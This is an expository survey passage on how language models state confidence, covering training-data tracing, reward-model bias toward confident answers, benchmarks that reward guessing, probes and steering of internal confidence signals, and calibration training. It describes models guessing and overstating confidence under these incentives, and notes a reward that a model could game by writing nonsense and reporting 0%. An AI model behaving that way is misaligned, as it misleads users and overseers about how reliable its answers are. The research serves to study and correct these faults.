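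To test whether a model can surpass its sources, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on chess games between people whose ratings were below a chosen limit. At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its sources, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of variety in the games. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further ways for a model to surpass its sources. It can select the right expert for each question, or combine skills to answer questions that none of the experts could.

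With pooling, a model needn't inherit each writer's mistakes, but greater accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. In the table's last row, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would raise the share of samples giving the more likely date from 70% to 84%. That date would still be right only 70% of the time, so confidence based on those samples would be too high.

Pooling many people's writing can't correct stated confidence if all the writers overstate it. If a hundred people all write "I'm certain", a model can't learn a more cautious phrase from them. Even if half wrote "90%" and half wrote "50%", a model imitating them would produce each figure half the time rather than automatically averaging them. The average would still describe the writers' confidence in their own answers.

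### Tracing stated confidence to training text

The imitation argument suggests that a model might learn how people talk about confidence without learning when that confidence is justified. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for direct evidence of this in training data. Their method, TracVC, compares the influence of text about a question with that of text about confidence. It has four steps:

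1. Ask a model a question, then ask for the probability that its answer is correct.
2. Find the ten training documents that share the most wording with the question and answer, and the ten that share the most with the confidence request and the stated number.
3. Estimate how strongly each document influenced the exchange.
4. Compare every document in the first group with every document in the second, which gives 100 comparisons per question.

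The third step compares gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which small changes to a model's parameters would raise its loss on a piece of text most quickly. If two pieces of text have similar gradients, training on one should also make the other more likely. Xia and colleagues measure the similarity as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To save computation, they use only the gradients with respect to the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token when it enters the network.

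They then calculate the content-to-confidence ratio, in which each comparison counts for the document with the higher influence score:

ratio = comparisons won by content documents / comparisons won by confidence documents

A ratio above 1 means documents about the question's content usually had more influence. The researchers used OLMo models, whose training data is public, and five sets of questions. The table combines documents from pre-training and post-training. Its third column gives the share of comparisons that each ratio implies.

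| Model | Content-to-confidence ratio | Comparisons won by content | Ratio without the stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% | 0.75 |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% | 1.41 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% | 1.17 |

Of the three models, only OLMo2-13B was usually influenced more by documents about confidence than by documents with relevant content. Xia and colleagues suggest that it may imitate expressions of certainty without basing them on relevant content. They also suggest larger models may be more sensitive to such surface patterns, but comparing one 13-billion-parameter model with two smaller ones isn't enough to show that size makes the difference.

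The result also depends on how one summarises the scores. For OLMo2-13B, the ten content documents generally had a higher average influence score than the ten confidence documents, which is the opposite of the result from the ratio. Xia and colleagues prefer the ratio because it limits the effect of extreme scores. They acknowledge that estimates for individual documents are noisy and can poorly predict the effect of retraining the model without that document.

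The choice of documents is another limitation. The search matches words, so it can miss a relevant page that uses different wording and include an irrelevant one that contains "confidence". Ten documents of each kind are also a tiny part of the training data. Some documents discuss both the subject of the question and how sure to be about it.

I think the last column of the table raises a more serious problem, because removing the stated number from the exchange barely changed the ratios. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also suggests that the ratio measures influence on the whole exchange and does little to explain why the model chose 90% over 60%. The ratio also doesn't measure calibration, since a model could draw on relevant documents and still be overconfident, or learn from general examples how to use a probability scale well. TracVC is therefore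 weak evidence for the imitation argument, even though OLMo2-13B's ratio fits it.

### Which kind of confidence is at risk

The argument is strongest against stated confidence. In ordinary text, phrases such as "I'm sure" and "90%" describe the writer's knowledge, so a model can predict them well without assessing its own knowledge. This is true even when the writer is well calibrated. A model could learn to write "a 70% chance of rain" in the right places, but the forecaster chose the number using weather data that the model may not have.

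Probabilities from sampled answers are much less vulnerable, because pre-training penalises a model for putting too much probability on the wrong text. They are most likely to mislead when many writers share a mistake. The MMLU results for six base models fit this distinction, since the models' option probabilities were much better calibrated than their stated percentages.

P(True) falls in between. The training text includes exam answers, corrections on forums and quizzes where a host tells contestants whether they are right. To predict these verdicts, a model has to estimate whether an answer is correct, regardless of how confident the person giving it was. This may be why P(True) was well calibrated for three of the six base models. P(True) would work less well if most of the answers in the text came from people who already knew them, as in the example with the boxes.

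Even a model's stated confidence doesn't always simply copy human behaviour. According to Perceptronics, warning people about overconfidence did not improve their calibration, but asking them for reasons they might be wrong did. In Hsiao's tests, a warning helped the models. Those models had been through post-training, however, so their response to the warning may have come from that training and not from imitating human writing.

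## What post-training changes, and whether models know more than they state

Most people use post-trained models, so it matters how much of a base model's calibration post-training preserves. The best-known evidence that post-training can damage calibration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's calibration before and after reinforcement learning.

### GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning

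Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was much worse afterwards. Confidence here means the probability GPT-4 gave to the option letter.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint these plots in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and attribute the difference to what each stage of training rewards. Like Nakkiran and colleagues, they argue that pre-training should remove most of any calibration error that a simple rescaling of the probabilities would fix. They measure this error as the gap between two shares: the share of the model's own responses to which it assigns a probability above a fixed threshold, and the same share for training responses. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and needn't keep this gap small. The Mistral comparison, in which the version trained on preferences was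 the badly calibrated one, fits this account.

The GPT-4 plots don't measure stated confidence, which was quite accurate in some of Tian and colleagues' tests. They also don't show that the option probabilities had lost their information. Raising the temperature largely corrected the probabilities of the post-trained model that Kadavath and colleagues tested, which suggests that post-training had mainly made them too extreme.

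Moving away from the training text can also be useful. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model with a small gap of this kind must make mistakes on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, they expect it to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A post-trained model can avoid such errors, and so mislead fewer users, by answering "I don't know" much more often than people do in the training text.

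### Reward models that prefer confident answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, a separate network that learns from people's choices how to score responses. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favour high stated confidence. They made two copies of responses that people had preferred or rejected, adding a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. They then had reward models compare the two copies.

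The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score. That is reasonable for a good response, but they did so even for responses that people had rejected. When the researchers gave the rejected response a high confidence score and the preferred one a low score, the reward models chose the rejected response much more often than without the scores.

To see how this affects training, Leng and colleagues started with versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They trained these with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In some runs, they added a request for confidence to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. The table shows Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without reasoning first.

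| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Always-certain ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.282 | 0.589 |
| PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.236 | 0.582 |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 0.225 | 0.511 |

The paper's results for ordinary PPO are more mixed than its claim that the method worsens calibration. Across six sets of questions and two prompting styles, ordinary PPO lowered Llama's ECE in nine of 12 comparisons, partly because accuracy often rose. PPO with requests for confidence raised ECE in nine of 12. On grade-school maths without reasoning, that version got 10.5% of the problems right. Its ECE of 0.895 and AUROC of 0.5 are what a model with that accuracy would score if it always claimed full confidence.

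The bias therefore seems to do most harm when the training includes stated confidences for the reward model to score. Leng and colleagues' correction supports this explanation. When they adjusted the reward model to favour low confidence on rejected responses, Llama's ECE on CommonsenseQA fell to 0.121. Its AUROC was still only 0.557, so the correction improved the scale of the stated confidences more than their ranking.

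### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues argue that a different incentive leads models to guess when they should decline to answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever q is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns 1/365 of a point on average.

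The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors and to state the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when q is greater than t, so the penalty sets a confidence threshold. A penalty of 1 point gives a threshold of 50%, 3 points gives 75% and 9 points gives 90%. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

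Suppose a model takes a 100-question test. It answers 60 questions correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 20% chance of being right. The table gives its expected score.

| Points lost per error | "I don't know" on the other 40 | Guessing on the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 9 | 60 | −220 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing raises the score by eight points and adds 32 wrong answers. A developer who used this score to choose between two versions of a model would pick the one that guesses.

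Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses on a scale and could give partial credit. *Humanity's Last Exam* is among the nine because its main score is accuracy, although its leaderboard also reports calibration error.

An evaluator can test calibration without asking for a percentage by giving the model a confidence threshold. The model should answer when its chance of being right is above the threshold and decline when it is below. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and propose checking it by comparing accuracy and error rates at several thresholds.

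Their argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much this has shaped any particular model. It also explains guessing better than it explains inflated percentages. A test that scores only accuracy doesn't score stated confidence, so a model could guess and say it was 20% confident without losing points. The bias that Leng and colleagues found in reward models explains high stated confidence more directly.

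### Looking for a better estimate inside the model

Post-training might teach a model to state 95% confidence on every question while the network still contains information about which answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers can look for this information by training a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's activations (the numbers each layer computes for each token) to predict whether an answer is right.

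*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 4B, cites probes with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where stated confidence was close to chance. It calls this a "readout failure", meaning that the information exists but does not reach the model's stated confidence.

A successful probe shows that someone with graded answers can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers can test whether the model uses it more directly by changing the activations. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of a model into another and check whether the output changes to match. In activation steering, they add a chosen pattern, or direction, to the activations and measure how the output shifts.

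### When the model computes its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, used both methods to test whether a model computes the confidence it states only when asked, or forms an estimate while answering and retrieves it later. Their main tests used Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question and the model's own answer, followed by instructions to pick a confidence class without reasoning first. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

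The researchers focused on the line break directly after the answer. The model processes text from left to right, so at this point it has no information that a request for confidence will follow. They found several signs that it had already computed one:

- Steering the activations at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon just before the confidence worked best later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token after the line break had no effect.
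- Replacing the activations of the answer with averages from other questions reduced stated confidence to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, brought part of it back.
- Moving line-break activations from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect.

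They also stopped the final colon from drawing on certain earlier tokens. In a shortened prompt, blocking its access to the line break changed about 21% of the model's ratings, while blocking its access to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Together these results support the view that the model mostly retrieves a stored estimate. Kumaran and colleagues don't claim that this is the only route, and the 21% figure is consistent with there being others.

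The stored estimate reflected more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

However, a richer assessment isn't necessarily more accurate. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.71. Since the two signals overlap so little, combining them might work better than using either alone.

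The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little visible effect. The researchers attribute this to the written reasoning, which gives the model other places to carry information about confidence.

### A small set of components that raises confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence up. They studied the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, which answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. To measure how much a model favored high ratings, they subtracted the average logit of a set of low ratings from the average logit of a set of high ones.

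The researchers selected cases in which the model was confidently wrong and its confidence dropped when they replaced its answer with the correct one. They then traced which internal components produced this difference in confidence. The ten most important components were largely the same across three sets of questions, and those with a confirmed effect were mostly in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, removing the 3,000 most important connections, out of about 528,000, eliminated 75% to 79% of the tendency towards high confidence ratings.

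Next, they steered these ten components away from high confidence and tested the models on all the questions, not just the selected cases. The table shows the steering strength that gave the lowest ECE on these same questions.

| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.111 | 0.430 | 0.130 |
| Qwen, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.103 | 0.485 | 0.159 |
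| Qwen, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.263 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.020 | 0.495 | 0.161 |
| Llama, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.453 | 0.199 |
| Llama, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.074 | 0.265 | 0.242 |

These are large improvements, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved similarly on PopQA, where its ECE fell from 0.647 to 0.068. But lowering every confidence score by a similar amount would also reduce ECE in a model that is nearly always overconfident. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show directly whether steering helped the model distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

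Judging by the Brier scores, steering didn't help much. Qwen got 62.5% of the MMLU questions right, so reporting 62.5% confidence on every question would have scored 0.234, better than the steered model's 0.263. On NQOpen, where it got about a fifth right, reporting that accuracy on every question would have scored about the same as the steered model's 0.159. Platt scaling, an ordinary recalibration method that fits two numbers to graded answers, also did better than steering, with a lower ECE in all four comparisons.

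Another test asked whether these components respond to truth. One question concerned the occupation of Henry Feilden, and Qwen had answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", with another wording of it, with the plausible but wrong "priest", or with "board game". Across many such questions, these are the average changes in the leaning towards high ratings:

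| Replacement for the model's answer | Change |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | −8.68 |

Confidence fell about as much for a wrong replacement answer as for the correct one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components express confidence in the model's answer largely regardless of whether it is true.

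The selection of cases makes this harder to interpret. If everything the model has learned supports "architect", even a sound estimate of the chance that the answer is correct should fall when someone substitutes "politician". The test shows that these components don't detect the truth, but the result could come from either an automatic boost for the model's own answer or a sound estimate based on wrong information about Feilden.

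### Accuracy and stated confidence in separate directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared the internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer every question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked, without solving the problem, to rate its chances of answering correctly.

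Both probes worked on new questions. In the Qwen base model, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in its target and the confidence probe up to 85%. But the directions they used were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer. Changing the activations along one direction would therefore barely move the other probe's prediction.

A near-zero cosine is not very surprising, because activations have thousands of dimensions and two random directions in such a space are usually close to perpendicular. It shows that the two signals have no special alignment, but not that anything keeps them apart. To check for more complicated overlap, Miao and Ungar extracted ten directions for each signal. Removing all ten accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its explanatory power, which is stronger evidence that the model encodes the two separately.

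They also report that the two signals conflicted when a single prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution. With a different measure of direction, the cosine reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, so the result doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues' finding that models report confidence better after reasoning.

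Miao and Ungar used the accuracy probe to choose a target for each question and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. On maths problems, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. They measured these errors against the share of 50 attempts that the model got right, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those for single answers.

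The useful information in this procedure comes from the probe, so a user could read the probe's prediction directly and skip the steering, which only makes the model state roughly the same number. Training the probe also required many graded answers. The results therefore support the claim that a model contains a usable estimate of its accuracy, but not the claim that a user can get that estimate by asking.

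### What the interventions can and cannot prove

Steering shows that activations in a certain place can change the output, but not that the model normally changes its confidence that way or that the direction represents uncertainty. A direction that only makes high numbers more likely could pass the same test. Patching in activations from a real run is more natural, and the swaps by Kumaran and colleagues are good evidence that activations at the line break carry information specific to confidence.

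Probes can detect information that has little influence on the confidence a model states. Kumaran and colleagues could predict both correctness and stated confidence from activations at the token after the line break, even though steering there had no effect.

Evidence from base models also doesn't establish what post-training does. Miao and Ungar found that steering directions from base models still worked on the post-trained versions. In Llama, these directions could lower average stated confidence from 88% to 11% or raise it to 96%. The mechanism for stating confidence therefore survived post-training in some form, but this doesn't show that the accuracy signal survived equally well, or that post-training separated the two.

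All these models have between 3 and 27 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Researchers chose them because their weights are public, which lets researchers read and change activations. Larger models may assess their answers differently, and outside researchers can't run the same experiments on models with private weights. The main tests also used short answers, with little or no reasoning before the stated confidence.

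### Faulty reporting or missing information

The two problems need different solutions. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 1,000 answers and gets 700 right. If its activations separate the answers into 600 that are right 90% of the time and 400 that are right 40% of the time, the fault is in the reporting. A better prompt, steering or training could get the model to state 90% for the first group and 40% for the second, which would calibrate its confidence and raise its AUROC from 0.5 to 0.79.

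In another version, nothing the model has computed distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. The best possible confidence is then 70% on every answer. Recalibration could still bring the ECE to zero, but asking for the confidence differently could not raise the AUROC above 0.5. The model would need new information, such as search results, or further reasoning that produces evidence it had not yet computed.

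A fall in ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model contains a better estimate than it states, because ECE would fall in both versions. Better discrimination is much stronger evidence. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) give a possible example in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*. They measured confidence from option probabilities after written reasoning, and told Phi-4 mini to avoid five phrases associated with high confidence. Its AUROC rose from 0.509 to 0.711 while its accuracy stayed at about 66%, so a change in wording alone seems to have made its confidence more informative. However, its Brier score worsened from 0.640 to 0.720.

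Probes don't always give a better estimate. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a classifier trained on internal features did worse than semantic entropy, which needed only sampled answers. For Gemma 3 27B, the gap between stated confidence and the token-probability measure was just 0.04. Some small models clearly hold more information about their errors than they state, but the amount left unstated varies with the model, the questions and the method used to detect it.

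## What models learn when they are trained to report confidence

If a model has information about its errors that it doesn't report, training might teach it to do so. The training examples have to come from the model's own results, because a person's confidence reflects what that person knows rather than what the model knows. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) reported what they believed was the first language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers.

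### GPT-3's confidence in its arithmetic

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" used arithmetic partly because different sums are hard for GPT-3 than for people, so copying human confidence would not have helped it. The study divided the questions into narrow types, such as adding numbers of a certain length, and measured GPT-3's accuracy on each type. That accuracy became the target confidence for every question of the type. If GPT-3 got 19% of one kind of rounding question right, it was trained to write "19%" after each answer of that kind.

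The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below a given number. The table gives Brier scores.

| Source of confidence | Multiplication and division | Several right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.155 | 0.220 |
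| P(True), trained | 0.117 | 0.337 |
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.104 | 0.374 |
| One fixed confidence for everything | 0.153 | 0.341 |

Trained stated confidence did much better than the alternatives on questions with several right answers, although it was too low. GPT-3's median accuracy was 65% on these questions and 21% on the training questions. On multiplication and division, trained stated confidence did no better than a fixed confidence. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 0.127 and 0.290 for what seems to be the same trained model.

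The targets also limited what GPT-3 could learn, because all questions of the same type had the same target. If GPT-3 usually fails at multiplying two-digit numbers, the target confidence for "10 × 10 = 100" is low too. A model that matched every target would be calibrated, but its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a question type.

Lin and colleagues found signs that GPT-3 had learned more than crude rules. A simple statistical model that used the length of the numbers, the operation and the number format did worse than GPT-3 on both test sets. Putting 50 solved examples in the prompt worked almost as well as training, which suggests that GPT-3 already had much of the relevant information.

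### Training on graded answers

Kapoor and colleagues trained on a grade for each answer instead of an average for each type of question. They collected about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets and had six LLaMA-2 and Mistral models answer them. They then trained each model to predict whether its answers were right, in three ways:

- **Probe:** a small neural network reads the activations in the model's last layer, and the model itself stays unchanged.
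- **LoRA:** the same network reads the activations, but training also adjusts the model through a small set of added weights.
- **LoRA with a prompt:** a prompt asks the model whether the answer is correct, and training teaches it to choose "i" for no or "ii" for yes. This is a trained form of P(True).

On multiple-choice MMLU, the probe alone beat the untrained methods. Good results on the free-text version required training the model itself, and LoRA with a prompt worked best. The choice of layer may have limited the probe's performance. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the study of Gemma 3 4B, a probe on a middle layer had an AUROC of 0.837, compared with 0.805 for one on the last layer.

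Training the model's own weights can pull it away from what it already does well. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's original predictions of the answer text. With the penalty, average ECE fell from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 70.2% to 71.6%. The penalty therefore mostly corrected the scale of the confidences and did little for their ranking. (The main text calls the penalty a KL divergence. The appendix says that KL did not work well enough and that they used a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence.)

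Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat the untrained methods. Adding more examples kept helping, but the gains were smaller after about 5,000. These are small datasets by the standards of model training, though grading the examples still requires knowing the correct answers.

### Judging the answer or recognising the subject

A model could predict how its answers will be graded by checking whether each answer fits the question, or by learning which subjects it is bad at. The second method doesn't require the model to check the answer, just as a teacher who speaks no French could predict a pupil's French marks from last year's report.

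Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the model was learning to recognise hard questions or to judge its answers. They kept the questions and grades in the training data but replaced the model's answers with wrong ones, so a model trained on this data could learn only from the questions. It did about as well as the probe, but much worse than a model trained on the real answers. Recognising hard questions therefore explained part of the result, and judging the answers explained a good deal more.

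The trained confidence also carried over to new material. The training data contained almost no social science, but confidence was about as good in those subjects as in others. LoRA with a prompt worked nearly as well when the question format changed between training and testing, although going from multiple choice to free text was harder than the reverse. It also gave lower confidence to unanswerable questions than untrained prompting did.

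Self-knowledge seems to have mattered little, since Mistral 7B learned to predict whether LLaMA-2 7B's answers were right and had a higher AUROC than LLaMA-2 7B did on its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues had found a small benefit from having a model predict its own success. If one model can learn to judge another, a company could use an open model to provide confidence scores for a closed model's answers, given enough graded answers.

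The hardest transfer test used the 62 easy coding problems on which untrained P(True) had done badly. The training data contained no code.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 2 | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
| Mistral 7B | 17 | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 13 | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

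Training improved the ranking, measured by AUROC, for all three models but worsened ECE for two. LLaMA-2's ECE implies an average confidence of roughly 50% in programs that worked 3% of the time. Its AUROC gain is also weak evidence, because changing the model's confidence in one working program could move the score by up to half.

### Scoring the percentage a model writes

This method needs two sets of weights, one to answer questions and one to judge the answers. Later methods train a single model to answer and to state its confidence as a percentage.

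Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score for this purpose. When the model is about to write its confidence, it has some probability wᵢ of writing each percentage i from 0 to 100. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

loss = Σᵢ wᵢ × (i/100 − y)²

The loss is the average Brier score of the percentages the model might write. Suppose its answer is wrong, and it has a 0.7 chance of writing "90%" and a 0.3 chance of writing "20%". The loss is then 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.58. Shifting probability from "90%" to "20%" lowers it.

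If an answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to q, so the loss rewards honest reporting, as the ordinary Brier score does. The method needs only a right-or-wrong grade for each answer, not a target confidence.

The proof describes the best possible result, which training may not reach. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the model has to infer q from other questions it sees as similar. If a false belief and a true one look the same to the model, the loss is lowest when it gives both the same confidence.

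Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several facts. Training took four minutes on four graphics processors. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and four other question sets. The figures for the other sets are simple averages.

| Model | HotpotQA ECE, before | HotpotQA ECE, after | Other sets ECE, before | Other sets ECE, after | Other sets AUROC, before | Other sets AUROC, after |
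|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 | 0.568 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 | 0.598 | 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 | 0.522 | 0.654 |

Qwen remained badly overconfident even on the kind of question it was trained on. Its use of a 0 to 9 scale, rather than percentages like Llama, doesn't seem to explain this, because Ministral used the same scale as Qwen and improved far more. Training with a proper loss evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration in practice.

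Calibration also depended on the training questions, and Llama was better calibrated on the dataset it was trained on. After training on grade-school maths, its ECE was 0.075 on maths and 0.231 on HotpotQA. After training on HotpotQA, it was 0.128 on maths and 0.041 on HotpotQA.

Llama also judged its answers better when it could see them. When it had to state its confidence before answering, its average ECE over all five sets rose from 0.108 to 0.177. In another test, the researchers trained Llama to judge GPT-4o's answers. Llama's judgments had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.164 and 0.595 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Like the Mistral result, this suggests that a judge doesn't need access to the internals of the model that answered.

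### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives them no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from that reward. With a stated confidence of p, the model receives

reward = y − (p − y)²

A right answer with 100% confidence earns 1 and a wrong one with 100% confidence earns −1. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

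q − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

For any answer, the second term is smallest when p = q, so stating the honest probability gives the highest expected reward. That reward is q², which rises with q, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 100% gives 0.20.

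The correctness term is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence has an expected reward of −0.24. It could do better by deliberately writing nonsense and reporting 0%, which gives a reward of 0. With a logarithmic penalty instead, the problem occurs even when the correctness term is included, because honestly reporting 60% has an expected reward of about −0.07. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded proper score avoids the problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

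The Qwen2.5 7B base model was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting passages, some of which lacked the necessary evidence. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and then stated its confidence. The last two columns show averages across six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets ECE | Other sets AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
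| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate trained judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's ECE equalled its error rate and its AUROC was 0.50, the same scores a model would get by always claiming certainty. Adding the Brier penalty largely fixed this on HotpotQA and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

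Calibration was much weaker on the other question sets. On those sets, the model's confidences in different answers to the same question could also add up to more than 100%, even if only one answer could be right.

The combined model's advantage over a separate judge was smaller on maths. After training on 15,000 maths problems, both had an ECE of 0.10 on maths, but the judge had an AUROC of 0.78 and the combined model had 0.67. A short warm-up on written examples of uncertainty analysis raised the combined model's AUROC to 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

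The improvement came mostly from the reward and less from reasoning about uncertainty. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the model trained with the Brier penalty to skip that analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

### Accuracy on familiar topics, consistency elsewhere

Good scores don't show what a trained model bases its confidence on. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this by training ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The models gave their confidence before answering, without reasoning first.

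For each question, the researchers calculated two quantities from the model's option probabilities. Accuracy was the probability on the correct option. Output consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the option probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model puts 0.97 on one of four options and 0.01 on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong. Confidence that follows consistency would be high in both cases, and so would agreement between samples.

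Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy. Training raised it to 0.73 on topics left out of the training data, although the researchers measured confidence with a probe after training instead of asking for a percentage.

On science and medicine questions, the confidence that models were trained to report correlated more strongly with their consistency than with their accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the chance level.

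On arithmetic, by contrast, the same model's confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.84. But the held-out questions were easy multiplications, which closely resembled the harder multiplications and easy additions in the training set. When models trained on arithmetic answered questions on science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again.

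Yax and colleagues then measured how similar each test question was to its 100 nearest training questions. The less similar it was, the more closely confidence tended to follow consistency (correlation 0.49). Confidence also began to follow consistency early in training. The models later learned their accuracy on the science and medicine training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to new topics.

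The output layer directly determines the option probabilities, so a probe there might be reading consistency from them. To check this, the researchers retrained the models with the probe in the middle of the network. Confidence still tracked consistency on science and medicine, but the stronger link with accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared.

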